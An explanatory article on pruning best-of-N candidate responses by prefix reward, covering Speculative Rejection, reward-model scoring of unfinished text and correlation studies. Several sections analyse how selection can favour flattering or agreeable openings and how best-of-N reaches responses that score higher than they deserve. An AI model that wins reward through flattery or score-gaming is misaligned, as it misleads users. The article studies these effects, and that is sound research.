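# What early elimination of candidate responses by prefix reward selects for

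## What is early elimination by prefix reward, and why is it used?

Early elimination by prefix reward saves computation when a language model generates many responses to one prompt but the user will see only one. A second model, the reward model, scores the unfinished responses, and the system stops generating those with low scores. Researchers also call this pruning. Most of the text it prevents would have been discarded anyway. The risk is that the system judges each response by its opening, and a response can begin better or worse than it ends.

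### Sampling, scoring and best-of-N

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the prompt and the text so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a special token that marks the end. If $X$ is the prompt and $Y^{\le k}$ the first $k$ tokens of the response, the next token follows the distribution

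$$Y^{k+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid X, Y^{\le k}).$$

Because each step is a random draw, the same prompt can yield a different response on each run. The responses sampled for one prompt are called candidates, and the part of a candidate generated so far is its prefix. A prefix narrows what may follow but doesn't determine it, so two candidates that share their first fifty tokens can still end in opposite advice.

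A reward model turns a prompt and a response into a single number. Its training data are comparisons: a person, or sometimes another language model, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The standard recipe, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it, uses the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that the winner $y^w$ beats the loser $y^l$ is

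$$\sigma\big(r(x, y^w) - r(x, y^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

and training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, a lead of 3 points to 95%. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score for one prompt changes nothing. Scores therefore have no common scale across prompts, as Jacobson, Xie and Frazier point out in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026). Pruning is safe on this count, since it ranks candidates for one prompt only.

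The comparisons reflect the labellers' tastes as well as their judgment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that labellers sometimes favour a confident answer that is false. Any such preference is in the reward model before pruning begins.

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a reward model when answering a query. The system generates N complete candidate responses, scores them all and returns the highest scorer, leaving the language model unchanged. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, related techniques often run behind the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on a query. Developers also use best-of-N to make training data, so a bias in the selection can end up in the next model's weights. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) credit best-of-N with a key role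 in the making of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models.

Each additional candidate takes as much compute as the first but tends to improve the result less. When scores are independent draws with no ties, the next candidate after N has only a 1 in N + 1 chance of beating all the earlier ones. Candidates can run in parallel, so the waiting time hardly rises with N, but memory limits how many can run at once. The software stores intermediate results for every token of every candidate, so memory use grows in proportion to the candidates' length. On one H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, Sun and colleagues could finish at most 120 candidates at once. They put practical values of N between 4 and 128, and the values that might match the best training-based methods between 1,000 and 60,000.

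### Speculative Rejection

Sun and colleagues published their answer, Speculative Rejection, in October 2024, and the idea of pruning best-of-N by prefix reward starts there. They had noticed that best-of-N leaves much of a GPU's memory empty early on, when all the candidates are short. Their algorithm fills that space with extra candidates and gets rid of them as the space runs out:

1. Start with a batch far larger than the hardware could finish, for instance 5,000 candidates. The exact size depends on the GPU's memory and the length of the prompt.
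2. Extend all of them in parallel until memory is nearly full. The token count at that moment is the decision point. Nobody sets it in advance.
3. Score every prefix with the reward model. This score is the prefix reward. A candidate that has already ended receives its ordinary score, the final reward.
4. Compute a cutoff $r_{\text{cut}} = q_\alpha(\mathcal{R}_{\text{partial}})$, the value below which a fraction $\alpha$ of the scores lie, and stop every unfinished candidate under it. The fraction $\alpha$ is the rejection rate; at $\alpha = 0.5$ the lower half goes.
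5. Extend the survivors into the freed memory until it fills again, and repeat the scoring and the cut until no candidate is left unfinished.
6. Return the candidate with the highest final reward among those that reached their end.

The cutoff in step 3 comes from a list that mixes the final rewards of short, finished candidates with the prefix rewards of long, unfinished ones. If finishing tends to raise a candidate's score, early finishers raise the cutoff for candidates still being generated.

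A rough calculation shows how early the cuts happen. Suppose memory can hold 120 candidates at the maximum response length. Memory use grows with the number of candidates times their length, so 5,000 candidates fill it at 120/5,000, or 2.4%, of the maximum length. Halving the batch doubles the room for each survivor, so the next two cuts come at about 4.8% and 9.6%. After the third cut, seven eighths of the candidates are gone, and no survivor has passed a tenth of the maximum length. Typical responses are shorter than the maximum, so the cuts come proportionally later in them, and a long prompt also changes the numbers, but most candidates are still eliminated on the basis of their openings.

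To show why openings might suffice, Sun and colleagues take a prompt that asks for the best way to hack into someone's bank account and steal money. They compare two candidates:

| Candidate's opening | Prefix reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses flatly and calls the act illegal | 2.92 | 8.19 |
| Begins to describe how hackers usually proceed | −1.88 | −0.50 |

The refusal leads by 4.80 points at the decision point and by 8.69 at the end, so stopping the second candidate early would still have kept the higher-scoring response. In a larger test, 1,000 responses to a prompt were sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and their prefixes were scored at 256 tokens. The candidate with the best final reward, evidently the refusal again, had a prefix reward of 2.92. Stopping every candidate below 2.92 would have kept this winner and saved about 85.5% of the tokens. But that cutoff can be known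 only after all 1,000 candidates are finished. The quantile in step 4 is a substitute for it, and the eventual winner may fall below that quantile.

The example is also an easy case for the method. The first sentence of a response nearly settles whether it refuses or complies, and for this prompt that is most of the information needed to score it. The merit of a medical explanation or a piece of debugging advice may not be clear until much later in the response. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the text can take an unexpected turn and that reward models normally learn from full responses. They rely on a positive correlation between prefix and final rewards, which they checked on 100 prompts.

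### What it saves

The main test ran Speculative Rejection on a single H100 with prompts from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions. The baseline was best-of-N, with N doubling from 120 to 3,840 and one GPU counted for every 120 candidates. When Llama-3-8B generated the responses and the reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored them, best-of-N needed between 16 and 32 GPUs, or between 1,920 and 3,840 finished responses, to match the reward that Speculative Rejection reached on one GPU in similar time. The gain was smaller with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a version of the same model further trained to follow instructions. It generates shorter responses, so memory fills less often and there are fewer rounds of rejection.

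Some of the advantage in speed may come from the software, since the pruned runs used a purpose-built engine and best-of-N used a standard library function. Sun and colleagues give no error bars either, because repeating the runs would have cost too much. Neither point is likely to undo a gap of this size. The more important limit for the present question is the yardstick. "Reward" here means the final reward from the same reward model that did the pruning, so the result establishes that pruning finds high scorers cheaply. It leaves open what those high scorers are like. (They also had GPT-4-Turbo judge the responses, which is a separate kind of evidence.)

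The rejection rate $\alpha$ determines how much the result depends on the first round of scoring. At $\alpha = 0$ with a starting batch of N, the algorithm is best-of-N. On the rough figures above, getting from 5,000 candidates down to 120 takes about 36 rounds at $\alpha = 0.1$, six at 0.5 and two at 0.9. The first cut comes at the same point in all three cases, so at 0.9 the system discards nine tenths of the pool based on the first 2.4% of full length. At 0.1 it discards only the bottom tenth there and generates a little more of the remaining responses before the next cut. As expected, Sun and colleagues found that a low rate yields a higher final reward but takes slightly longer, because the reward model has to run more often and the batches stay larger.

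### From whole responses to reasoning traces

Later work applied the idea to mathematical and scientific reasoning. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) prunes within single steps of a solution. It uses a process reward model, which scores each step instead of the finished response, and applies it after the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of a step. Weak attempts stop there, while the rest complete the step and branch into new attempts. This reduces computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9. The savings became more attractive with reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer. *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (Bi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cuts 64 reasoning traces to 8 after 2,048 tokens. *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues,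 2026) replaces pruned traces with new branches from high-scoring prefixes, but it doesn't branch from a trace until the trace reaches a set length, because early scores are noisy. By November 2026, pruning was one of several established options for reducing the computation that best-of-N requires. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that it could be combined with their own method, which decides how many candidates to draw.

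Most of these newer systems score responses by estimating whether a solution will turn out correct, often from the language model's internal activations. These scores depend little on what labellers liked, so a flattering first sentence raises them less. The worry about pleasing openings therefore applies mainly to pruning with reward models trained on preferences, as Speculative Rejection does.

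### What pruning could change

With the same prompt, language model and reward model, best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest final reward, while pruning chooses only among candidates whose prefixes passed every cut. Which responses does pruning keep that best-of-N would not have chosen, and do they have anything in common?

The responses that survive early elimination may share an agreeable start. Praise for the question, agreement with the user's view, and a modest "I'm not entirely sure" all fit in an opening, whereas a correct answer that follows a slow or blunt start does not. A trait is front-loaded if it raises the prefix reward more than it raises the final reward. Early elimination favours front-loaded traits more than full scoring would. If flattery raises the final reward just as much as the prefix reward, best-of-N will favour it too, and early elimination is not the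 cause.

Pruning might do harm or good in three ways, one of which is by changing the quality of the final response. It can at best match the final reward of best-of-N on the same starting pool, because it picks its winner from a subset of that pool. Its effect on how well the response meets the user's needs is less certain, since the highest-scoring response is not always the best. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) ran best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512, as the search reached responses that scored higher than they deserved. Pruning the top scorer early may therefore sometimes lead to a better response.

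Early elimination can change the traits of the surviving responses even when it doesn't change their quality. Suppose ten candidates would end with nearly equal rewards, and five of them open with praise. Keeping only those five barely lowers the final reward, but the user will then read a response that opens with praise. Survivors can also be so similar that they share the same faults. *Direct Pass@k Optimization for Thought Pruning* (Salmani, Javanmard and colleagues, 2026) shows a problem with 128 reasoning traces where the 16 prefixes that a correctness predictor ranked highest lay close together and all led to wrong answers. Sixteen traces picked at random included 7 correct ones. This is a single problem chosen to illustrate the failure, but it shows why the makeup of the surviving group needs to be checked as well as its average score.

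Then there is the strength of selection. On the same GPU, best-of-N chooses from 120 candidates and pruning from perhaps 5,000, and a larger pool gives any leaning of the reward model more to work with. One can put a ceiling on this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a bound by Beirami and colleagues on how far best-of-n can move from the language model's ordinary output, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions:

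$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For n = 120 this is 3.8, and for n = 5,000 it is 7.5. Any rule that returns one of n independent samples, with or without pruning, has a slightly looser ceiling of $\log n$, because it can make a response at most n times as likely as it was. For a pool of 5,000, that ceiling is 8.5. These are limits, not measurements, but they would allow a pruned search on one GPU to drift about twice as far as best-of-120 on the same machine.

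Comparing pruning with best-of-120 shows what to expect from a given GPU. But if the pruned responses are more flattering, the cause could be either the early cuts or the larger pool of candidates. Isolating the effect of the cuts requires finishing all 5,000 candidates, scoring them with the same reward model, and comparing the winner with the response that pruning returned.

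## What does a reward model measure when it reads an unfinished response?

At a decision point, pruning depends on a forecast of how each candidate would score once finished. The natural forecast is the prefix value, the average final reward over all the ways the language model might continue the text:

$$V(X, Y^{\le k}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(X, Y)\;\big|\;X, Y^{\le k}\,\big].$$

One could estimate a prefix's expected final reward by generating a hundred continuations, scoring the finished responses and taking the mean, but that would take far more compute than pruning saves. Speculative Rejection instead uses the prefix reward, $r(X, Y^{\le k})$. The software gives the reward model the fragment in place of a whole response, and the model scores it as if the answer ended there.

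Prefix value depends on the language model as well as the text. A capable model may recover from a clumsy first paragraph where a weaker one would not, so the same fifty tokens can have a higher value with the capable model. Their prefix reward is the same with either model, because the reward model takes only the prompt and the text as input.

Prefix value is also consistent across lengths, which prefix reward is not guaranteed to be. The value of a prefix equals the average value of the prefixes one token longer, weighted by how likely each next token is. The average prefix value over everything the model might write for a prompt is therefore the same at token 10, at token 200 and at the end, where it equals the mean final reward.

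### An example where the two disagree

Suppose a user asks whether to refinance a mortgage now that rates have fallen by half a point. The numbers here are invented.

| Prefix | Prefix reward | Possible final rewards | Prefix value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great question! Refinancing can save you a lot of money, and you're smart to look into it." | 2.0 | 2 (70%) or 5 (30%) | 2.9 |
| "Divide the closing costs by what you would save each month. If the result is" | −1.0 | 6 (80%) or 1 (20%) | 5.0 |

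The praise is friendly and grammatical and could pass for a short, rather empty answer, while the calculation breaks off mid-sentence. The praise is arguably the better complete answer, but the calculation is a far more promising opening because it is already halfway to what the user needs. Cutting to one candidate at this point would keep the praise, whereas best-of-N would return the calculation 80% of the time. The reward model scores both texts sensibly as answers, and the error comes from using those scores to predict the quality of the finished responses.

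Sun and colleagues expect that reward models trained to predict the final score from any point in the text would be much more accurate for pruning. Even if a model predicted the average final score for each prefix exactly, some pruning errors would remain, because the search returns only the top scorer and an average doesn't show the chance of a very high score. Suppose one prefix always finishes at 5, while another finishes at 9 a fifth of the time and at 3 otherwise, for an average of 4.2. The first has the higher average, but if another candidate has already finished at 6, only the second can still beat it.

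### What training leaves open

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proved that preference training places no constraint on a reward model's scores for unfinished responses. The Bradley–Terry training objective uses only the scores for complete responses. If those stay the same, the scores for unfinished responses can change in any way without affecting the training loss.

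Their proof divides the score of a text into contributions from its tokens:

$$r(Y^{\le i} \mid X) = \sum_{j=1}^{i} r(Y^{j} \mid X, Y^{<j}).$$

Training determines the total reward for a complete response, but that total can be divided among the tokens in infinitely many ways. In the extreme case, the last token contributes the whole reward and every other token contributes zero. Such a model could rank finished responses perfectly, but every unfinished prefix would score zero, so pruning by prefix reward would be random.

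The theorem is about what training permits, and real reward models are unlikely to be that extreme. A neural network scores fragments with the same weights it uses for complete responses, and fragments share topic, tone and vocabulary with complete responses. A fragment's score is therefore an extrapolation from complete responses, possibly a decent one, but ordinary training includes no check of its accuracy.

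In a small check, Rashid and colleagues sampled 40 pairs of human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They cut a quarter of the pairs to 25% of their length, a quarter to 50% and a quarter to 75%, and left the rest whole. Two people picked the more promising summary in each pair. The scores of a reward model trained on complete summaries agreed with their picks 50%, 43% and 50% of the time on the fragments, and 80% of the time on the complete summaries. Agreement on the fragments was close to chance, but there were only about ten pairs at each length, and fewer once ties were removed. Anything from two to eight heads in ten coin flips is unsurprising, so even the 80% could be luck.

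Their larger experiments give a more mixed picture. ARGS, an earlier method, chooses each token partly by the reward that a full-response reward model gives the prefix. On the Reddit summaries, it raised the average final reward from −0.11 to 1.57 compared with ordinary sampling. Part of this gain may come from ARGS always taking the top-scoring token, while ordinary sampling draws at random. In English-to-German translation, the baseline also avoided random draws by taking the most likely token each time. ARGS lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 31.7 to 29.4, which is within the margin of error. Prefix rewards probably carry some information, but how much seems to depend on the task and on where the prefix ends.

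### Cuts in mid-sentence

Speculative Rejection stops all unfinished candidates at the same token count, wherever that falls in their sentences. If sentences average 20 tokens, only about one candidate in 20 will be at the end of a sentence. The others end in the middle of a clause, a list item or even a word. Much of the resulting loss in reward is common to all of them, so it doesn't change their ranking. The rest depends partly on where the cutoff happens to fall. A candidate stopped two words into a new sentence looks nearly complete, while one stopped just after "the main danger is" looks broken.

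Human and machine judges can be told not to penalize a response for being unfinished. When Rashid and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare responses, they told it not to deduct points if a length limit had cut a response off, but a standard reward model receives no such instruction.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, tried to choose better places to cut. Their method, CARDS, writes one response in short segments. It draws a segment, scores the whole text so far with an ordinary reward model, and either keeps the segment or draws another. A segment ends just before a point where the language model is unsure what comes next, as measured by the entropy of its next-token distribution:

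$$\mathcal{H}(t) = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid X, Y^{<t}) \,\log p(v \mid X, Y^{<t}) \;\ge\; \tau_u .$$

Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and high when many tokens are plausible. In language models, it tends to be low in the middle of a phrase and high at the first word of a new idea, so high entropy suggests that the previous idea has just ended. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the threshold $\tau_u$ was 3.0, which with natural logarithms corresponds to about 20 equally likely next tokens. A length limit, such as 32 tokens, keeps segments from getting too long.

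Li and colleagues measured scoring accuracy on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between pairs of assistant responses. When responses were cut based on uncertainty, an ordinary reward model came closer to its accuracy on complete responses than did two other methods of scoring partial text, both from work that cuts at fixed lengths. The same pattern held for another reward model on a second dataset. Because the other two methods also scored text differently, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of where the text was cut.

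Two further tests come closer to doing so, though they measure the final output rather than the accuracy of the scores. In one, CARDS ended each segment at a full stop. The final reward was 13.44, against 12.17 with uncertainty-based cuts, and GPT-4 rated the responses 7.80 against 7.66, but this method needed 55% more calls to the language model. Ending a segment on a complete thought therefore seems to matter more than entropy itself, which is just a way to find such endings with fewer calls.

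The other test is more worrying for pruning, which handles thousands of candidates at once. Li and colleagues generated several responses in parallel and ended every response's segment at the same moment, chosen by the average uncertainty across the batch. The final reward fell from 12.17 for one response at a time to 10.78 for two and 9.74 for four. GPT-4's ratings fell less, from 7.66 to 7.41 and 7.48. Cuts timed by the batch average were worse than cuts timed for each response, and Speculative Rejection times its cuts by memory use alone.

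Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the placement of cuts matters. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) say in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* that fixed-size blocks are good enough when a process reward model scores them. For chat prompts, however, they used a general reward model trained on human preferences. With it, their blockwise search beat best-of-30 for all eight language models on HH-RLHF, so fixed cuts evidently don't make prefix rewards useless. They did not report whether better-placed cuts would improve the result.

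Li and colleagues propose that, at well-chosen cuts, prefix reward approximately equals prefix value. Their evidence better supports the weaker claim that high-scoring prefixes tend to lead to high-scoring responses. They also found that longer prefixes of a randomly generated response generally score higher, so CARDS raises its acceptance threshold as the text grows. Average prefix value cannot rise with length in this way, so prefix rewards must start too low on average, even if they rank candidates well. An equal shortfall for every candidate would not change the ranking, but candidates differ in how much of their answer is still missing.

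### Missing conclusions

Choosing better places to cut cannot help a response whose main point comes last. Suppose two candidates contain the same five sentences, but one opens with its verdict and the other gives its reasons first. Their final rewards may be almost equal. After two sentences, the verdict-first candidate already looks like a partly supported answer, while the other doesn't yet seem to answer the question. If both are nearly certain to continue as described, their prefix values are also almost equal, even though their prefix rewards differ. Pruning would then select for the order of presentation, which makes an early verdict a front-loaded trait.

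Scoring prefixes can also penalize a response for putting its warnings last. A response that explains how to take a medicine and ends with the danger signs may look careless if the reward model scores it before the warning appears. A candidate that opens with the warning avoids this, even if the rest of its advice is thinner.

The timing of the first cut affects which candidates it favors. With a very large starting batch, the cut may come before most candidates have reached a conclusion, so the few that answer in the first sentence stand out. With a smaller batch, the cut comes later, and the candidates at risk are those that build up slowly to an answer.

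### Finished candidates in the same ranking

Speculative Rejection ranks finished and unfinished candidates together, so a short response that already has its conclusion and a proper ending is compared with longer ones that have neither yet. This suggests that the method favours responses that finish early.

A finished response should score higher for being complete but may score lower for being short, since longer texts tend to score higher. Its score also affects how many unfinished candidates are stopped, because all candidates share one cutoff. Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidates have finished and the cutoff is the median score, so the nominal rejection rate is 50%. If all 200 score above the cutoff, 500 of the 800 unfinished candidates are stopped, or 62.5%. If all 200 score below it, only 300 unfinished candidates are stopped, or 37.5%.

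Given the same pool of candidates, pruning returns a response that finished before the first cut at least as often as best-of-N does, however the reward model scores responses. This follows from the algorithm's rules, which keep any such early finisher eligible for the final choice. If an early finisher has the highest final reward in the pool, both methods return it. If a longer candidate has the highest final reward, best-of-N returns it, but pruning may already have stopped it and may return an early finisher instead.

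This is an inference about the direction of the effect, not its size. Sun and colleagues don't report how many of the returned responses finished early. The effect could be tiny, because a response that finishes early is returned only if it scores higher than every longer candidate that survives to the end.

The GPT-4-Turbo evaluation gives an indirect hint that Speculative Rejection may favour shorter responses. It reports each method's win rate against best-of-120, with and without a correction for the judge's preference for longer text. The correction usually raises the win rate of a method whose responses are shorter than the baseline's. Averaged over three language models, it raised Speculative Rejection's win rate by 3.8 points, from 66.2% to 70.0%. For best-of-N with larger N, it added at most 1.4 points. However, the two methods also ran on different software, and a win rate measures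 length only indirectly.

### How far a few words can move the score

The shortest prefix is a single token. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard, to score every token in each model's vocabulary as the response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama 3 have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma 2 have about 256,000.

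The prompt asks for one word, so each token is a complete answer, and the experiment shows how reward models score very short text rather than how they score the openings of longer responses. For example, "The" is a useless answer to this prompt, but many excellent responses to other prompts start with it, so its prefix value as a first token may be ordinary.

Which very short texts score well depends a good deal on the choice of reward model. Of two models from the same developer, one gave its highest scores to words like "love" and "wonder", while the other put "freedom" first. The lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence in one model and to scraps of program code in the other. In a related test, Christian and colleagues had the models rank more than 7,000 people, things and concepts, whose names averaged about two words. Agreement between pairs of reward models averaged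 0.55 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Some of the patterns had little to do with merit. When the prompt asked for the "best" thing, more common words scored higher in all ten models. After a correction for how positive the words were, this held in only two models for the "best" thing but in eight for the "worst" thing. Christian and colleagues suspect that reward models inherit a bias toward common words from the language models they are built on. If the same is true of phrases, stock openings could score higher too, though the experiment tested only single tokens. A few tokens, among them "depends" and "impossible", scored well as both the best and the worst thing ever, so a non-committal word can evidently earn a good score before the response has taken a position.

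In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much a short statement can change the score of a longer text. Their "prefix" is a sentence placed in front of a complete response, such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." They gave a reward model pairs of responses that differed only in this sentence. The model was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on answers from a Reddit forum for legal advice, with users' votes as the preferences. It preferred the response with "I am a woman." to the one with no statement about 99% of the time, and to the one with "I am a man." about 90% of the time.

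Those figures show how consistent the preference is but give little evidence of its strength, because when two texts are otherwise identical, even a minute bonus decides every comparison. A second test measured strength better by using pairs in which one response was better according to the votes. Without added statements, the model picked the better response 79% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." only to the worse response reduced this by 18 points, and adding "I am black." reduced it by 15. So four words or fewer could outweigh a real difference in quality in a fair number of pairs. Across seven model architectures, the average shift in accuracy for the gender statements ranged from 4 to 14 points.

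This suggests that, in pruning, a short opening could decide between candidates of similar merit and sometimes outweigh a real difference. But Kumar and colleagues' set-up differs from Speculative Rejection in important ways. Their models read both responses together and compare them, whereas the reward models used for pruning score each candidate separately. Their responses were also complete, so the models judged the added sentence alongside a whole answer. The added sentences were statements of gender and race, which they describe as diagnostic probes. They did not test ordinary openers such as praise, thanks or an apology, which could have a larger, smaller or opposite effect.

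## How well does an opening predict the final score and the human verdict?

Pruning works only if prefix rewards rank the candidates in roughly the same order as final rewards, with the eventual winner high enough to survive each cut. Researchers usually summarise this agreement as a correlation between prefix reward and final reward. Four studies of text have found positive, often high correlations, but their experiments differ a great deal. Even when the correlation is high, pruning has a fair chance of discarding the eventual winner and can still substantially favour one kind of response.

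### Two measures of agreement

Suppose candidate $i$ has prefix reward $X_i$ and final reward $Y_i$, and there are $N$ candidates. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (X_i - \bar X)(Y_i - \bar Y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (X_i - \bar X)^2 \, \sum_i (Y_i - \bar Y)^2}},$$

where $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$ are the averages. It is 1 for points on a rising line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Kendall's tau uses only the order of the scores:

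$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \operatorname{sgn}(X_i - X_j)\,\operatorname{sgn}(Y_i - Y_j).$$

Each pair of candidates adds 1 to the sum if both scores rank the two in the same order, and subtracts 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Without ties, the fraction of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a tau of 0.42 means 71% agreement and 0.84 means 92%.

Kendall's tau suits pruning better than the Pearson correlation does, because a cut depends only on rank. A few extreme responses can raise the Pearson correlation a lot. If five of 100 candidates are gibberish and score very low both early and late, the Pearson correlation may be high even though the order of the other 95, which are harder to tell apart, is close to random.

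### What the correlation studies measured

Sun and colleagues' design fits pruning best because it compares only candidates for the same prompt. They computed both coefficients separately for each of 100 AlpacaFarm prompts, using responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They plot the distributions without giving a summary number and conclude that the correlation is positive. They also expect it to vary between prompts, which would make harsh cuts safe for some and risky for others.

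In the bank-account example, the 85.5% saving in tokens implies that the eventual winner was in roughly the top 15% at 256 tokens. It would have survived a cut to the top half, but might not have survived a cut to the top tenth.

The other three studies each give a single figure. One of them, *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), is about making better preference data and checked the correlation as a preliminary step.

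| Study | Material | Prefix | Correlation with final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quamar and colleagues | 50 HH-RLHF prompts | First 32 tokens | Pearson 0.51, Kendall 0.42 |
| Quamar and colleagues | 50 HH-RLHF prompts | First 96 tokens | Pearson 0.97, Kendall 0.84 |
| Wang and colleagues | UltraFeedback prompts, five responses each | First 100 tokens | 0.81 |
| Cheshmi and colleagues | Steps of mathematical solutions | First 32 tokens of a step | Above 0.78 |
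| Cheshmi and colleagues | Steps of mathematical solutions | First 64 tokens of a step | Above 0.9 |

Similar token counts represent very different shares of the text across these studies. Quamar and colleagues capped responses at 128 tokens, so their 0.97 comes from prefixes that are at least three quarters complete. Their 0.51, from a quarter of the maximum length, is more relevant to early elimination, but Speculative Rejection can make its first cut much earlier, at 2.4% of its maximum length.

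A related problem is that short responses raise the correlation without showing that the early reward can forecast the final one. Wang and colleagues sampled some responses that were under 100 tokens long, so the "first 100 tokens" were the whole response and the two rewards were identical. As they point out, these responses form a straight line in their scatter plot.

### How mixing prompts raises the correlation

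Another weakness of the 0.81 correlation in *InCo-DPO* is that it comes from a single scatter plot combining responses to many prompts. Some prompts get high rewards almost whatever the model writes, and others get low ones. If these differences appear in both the prefix rewards and the final rewards, they create a correlation between the two. That correlation doesn't help pruning, which compares only responses to the same prompt.

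One can estimate the size of this effect with a simple formula. Let $W$ be the variance of scores among responses to one prompt, and $B$ the variance of the average score from prompt to prompt. Suppose that both are the same for prefix and final rewards, and that each prompt shifts the two rewards by the same amount. If the correlation within a prompt is $r$, the correlation in the combined data is

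$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{B + rW}{B + W}.$$

If rewards vary as much between prompts as within them, a combined correlation of 0.81 corresponds to 0.62 within a prompt. If differences between prompts account for three quarters of the total variance, it corresponds to 0.24. The within-prompt correlation for Wang and colleagues could be anywhere in this range or above it, since they don't report how much the average reward varied between prompts.

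Quamar and colleagues don't say whether they computed their correlations within each prompt or across all 50 together. If they combined the prompts, the correlation within a prompt, which is the one that matters for an early cut, could be well below 0.51.

### Predicting one step is easier than predicting a whole answer

Cheshmi and colleagues use "final" reward more narrowly than the other studies, to mean the score that a process reward model gives to one completed reasoning step. A correlation of 0.9 therefore means that the beginning of a step predicts that step's score, but not necessarily whether the whole solution, perhaps a dozen steps later, is correct.

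They also propose a simple model of how the correlation grows with length. Suppose every token adds a random amount to the reward, independently of the others and with the same variance $v$. After $k$ tokens out of a total of $L$, the prefix reward has variance $kv$ and the final reward has variance $Lv$. The two share only the first $k$ tokens, so their covariance is also $kv$, and the correlation is

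$$\frac{kv}{\sqrt{kv}\,\sqrt{Lv}} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{L}}.$$

A correlation of 0.5 with the final score requires a quarter of the text. A correlation of 0.8 requires 64% and 0.9 requires 81%, which leaves little computation to save.

Cheshmi and colleagues say that their measurements follow this curve, but the figures don't quite fit. A correlation of 0.78 at 32 tokens implies a step about 53 tokens long, which is shorter than a 64-token prefix. Many of the 64-token "prefixes" may therefore have been complete steps, which would explain why the correlation levels off there. Their other check avoids this problem by scoring each step at its halfway point. A straight line through those scores accounted for 63% of the variance in full-step scores with one reward model and 72% with another. These correspond to correlations of 0.79 and 0.85, both higher than the 0.71 that the square-root model predicts.

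The model does surprisingly well on chat responses for such a crude model. It predicts a correlation of 0.50 for the first 32 of 128 tokens, and Quamar and colleagues found 0.51. At 96 tokens it predicts 0.87, and they found 0.97. But the agreement at 32 tokens may be a coincidence, since many responses were probably shorter than 128 tokens.

In real text, an opening can determine more or less of the final reward than the model assumes. The first sentence of a refusal determines far more than its proportional share, while in a proof or a mystery story, the last paragraph may determine most of the reward. Cheshmi and colleagues name creative writing and code that needs backtracking as tasks where early rejection could stop the candidate that would have finished best.

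Even in mathematics, early cuts could still reduce accuracy despite a correlation of 0.78. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, cutting at 32 tokens lowered the accuracy of the smallest searches from 46.2% to 39.6% with a small Llama model and from 51.7% to 45.9% with a small Qwen model. With a cut at 128 tokens, Llama reached 45.5%, close to its accuracy without early rejection, and Qwen rose to 55.2%.

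### Why another test found almost no signal

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Alex Nikulkov, Meta) reports a result that seems to contradict all these correlations. When seven ordinary reward models saw only the first half of each of two responses, they picked the one that the dataset marks as better between 48% and 60% of the time. Chance would give 50%. With the full responses, they picked it 84% to 94% of the time.

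Part of the difference may come from how Nikulkov read the scores. He took the reward model's output at the middle token, where there is no end marker like the one that closes each response in training. Software that treats a fragment as a finished response can add that marker, which makes the input more like the training data even though the text is incomplete. He also compared scores with the preferences in the data, whereas the correlation studies compare a reward model's early scores with its own final scores, which can agree even when both are wrong.

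He retrained models to predict the final score at every token. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, picked the better response 88.9% of the time from the first half of the text and 93.6% of the time from the whole text. So in this dataset the first half contains most of what a model needs to tell the two responses apart, and the weak results were not due to missing information. An ordinary reward model may fail to extract that information. The result also depends on scale, since the smallest retrained model, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached only 63.5%.

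### How often would the winner survive?

A correlation across all candidates doesn't directly show how often pruning keeps the best one. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) makes this point about image generators and measures survival directly. When the search cut eight unfinished images to four a quarter of the way through the process, the image that would have ended with the highest reward survived 80% of the time. When it cut four to two at the halfway point, that image survived 90% of the time. If survival at each cut is independent, the best of eight gets through both about 72% of the time, compared with 25% if the search picked at random.

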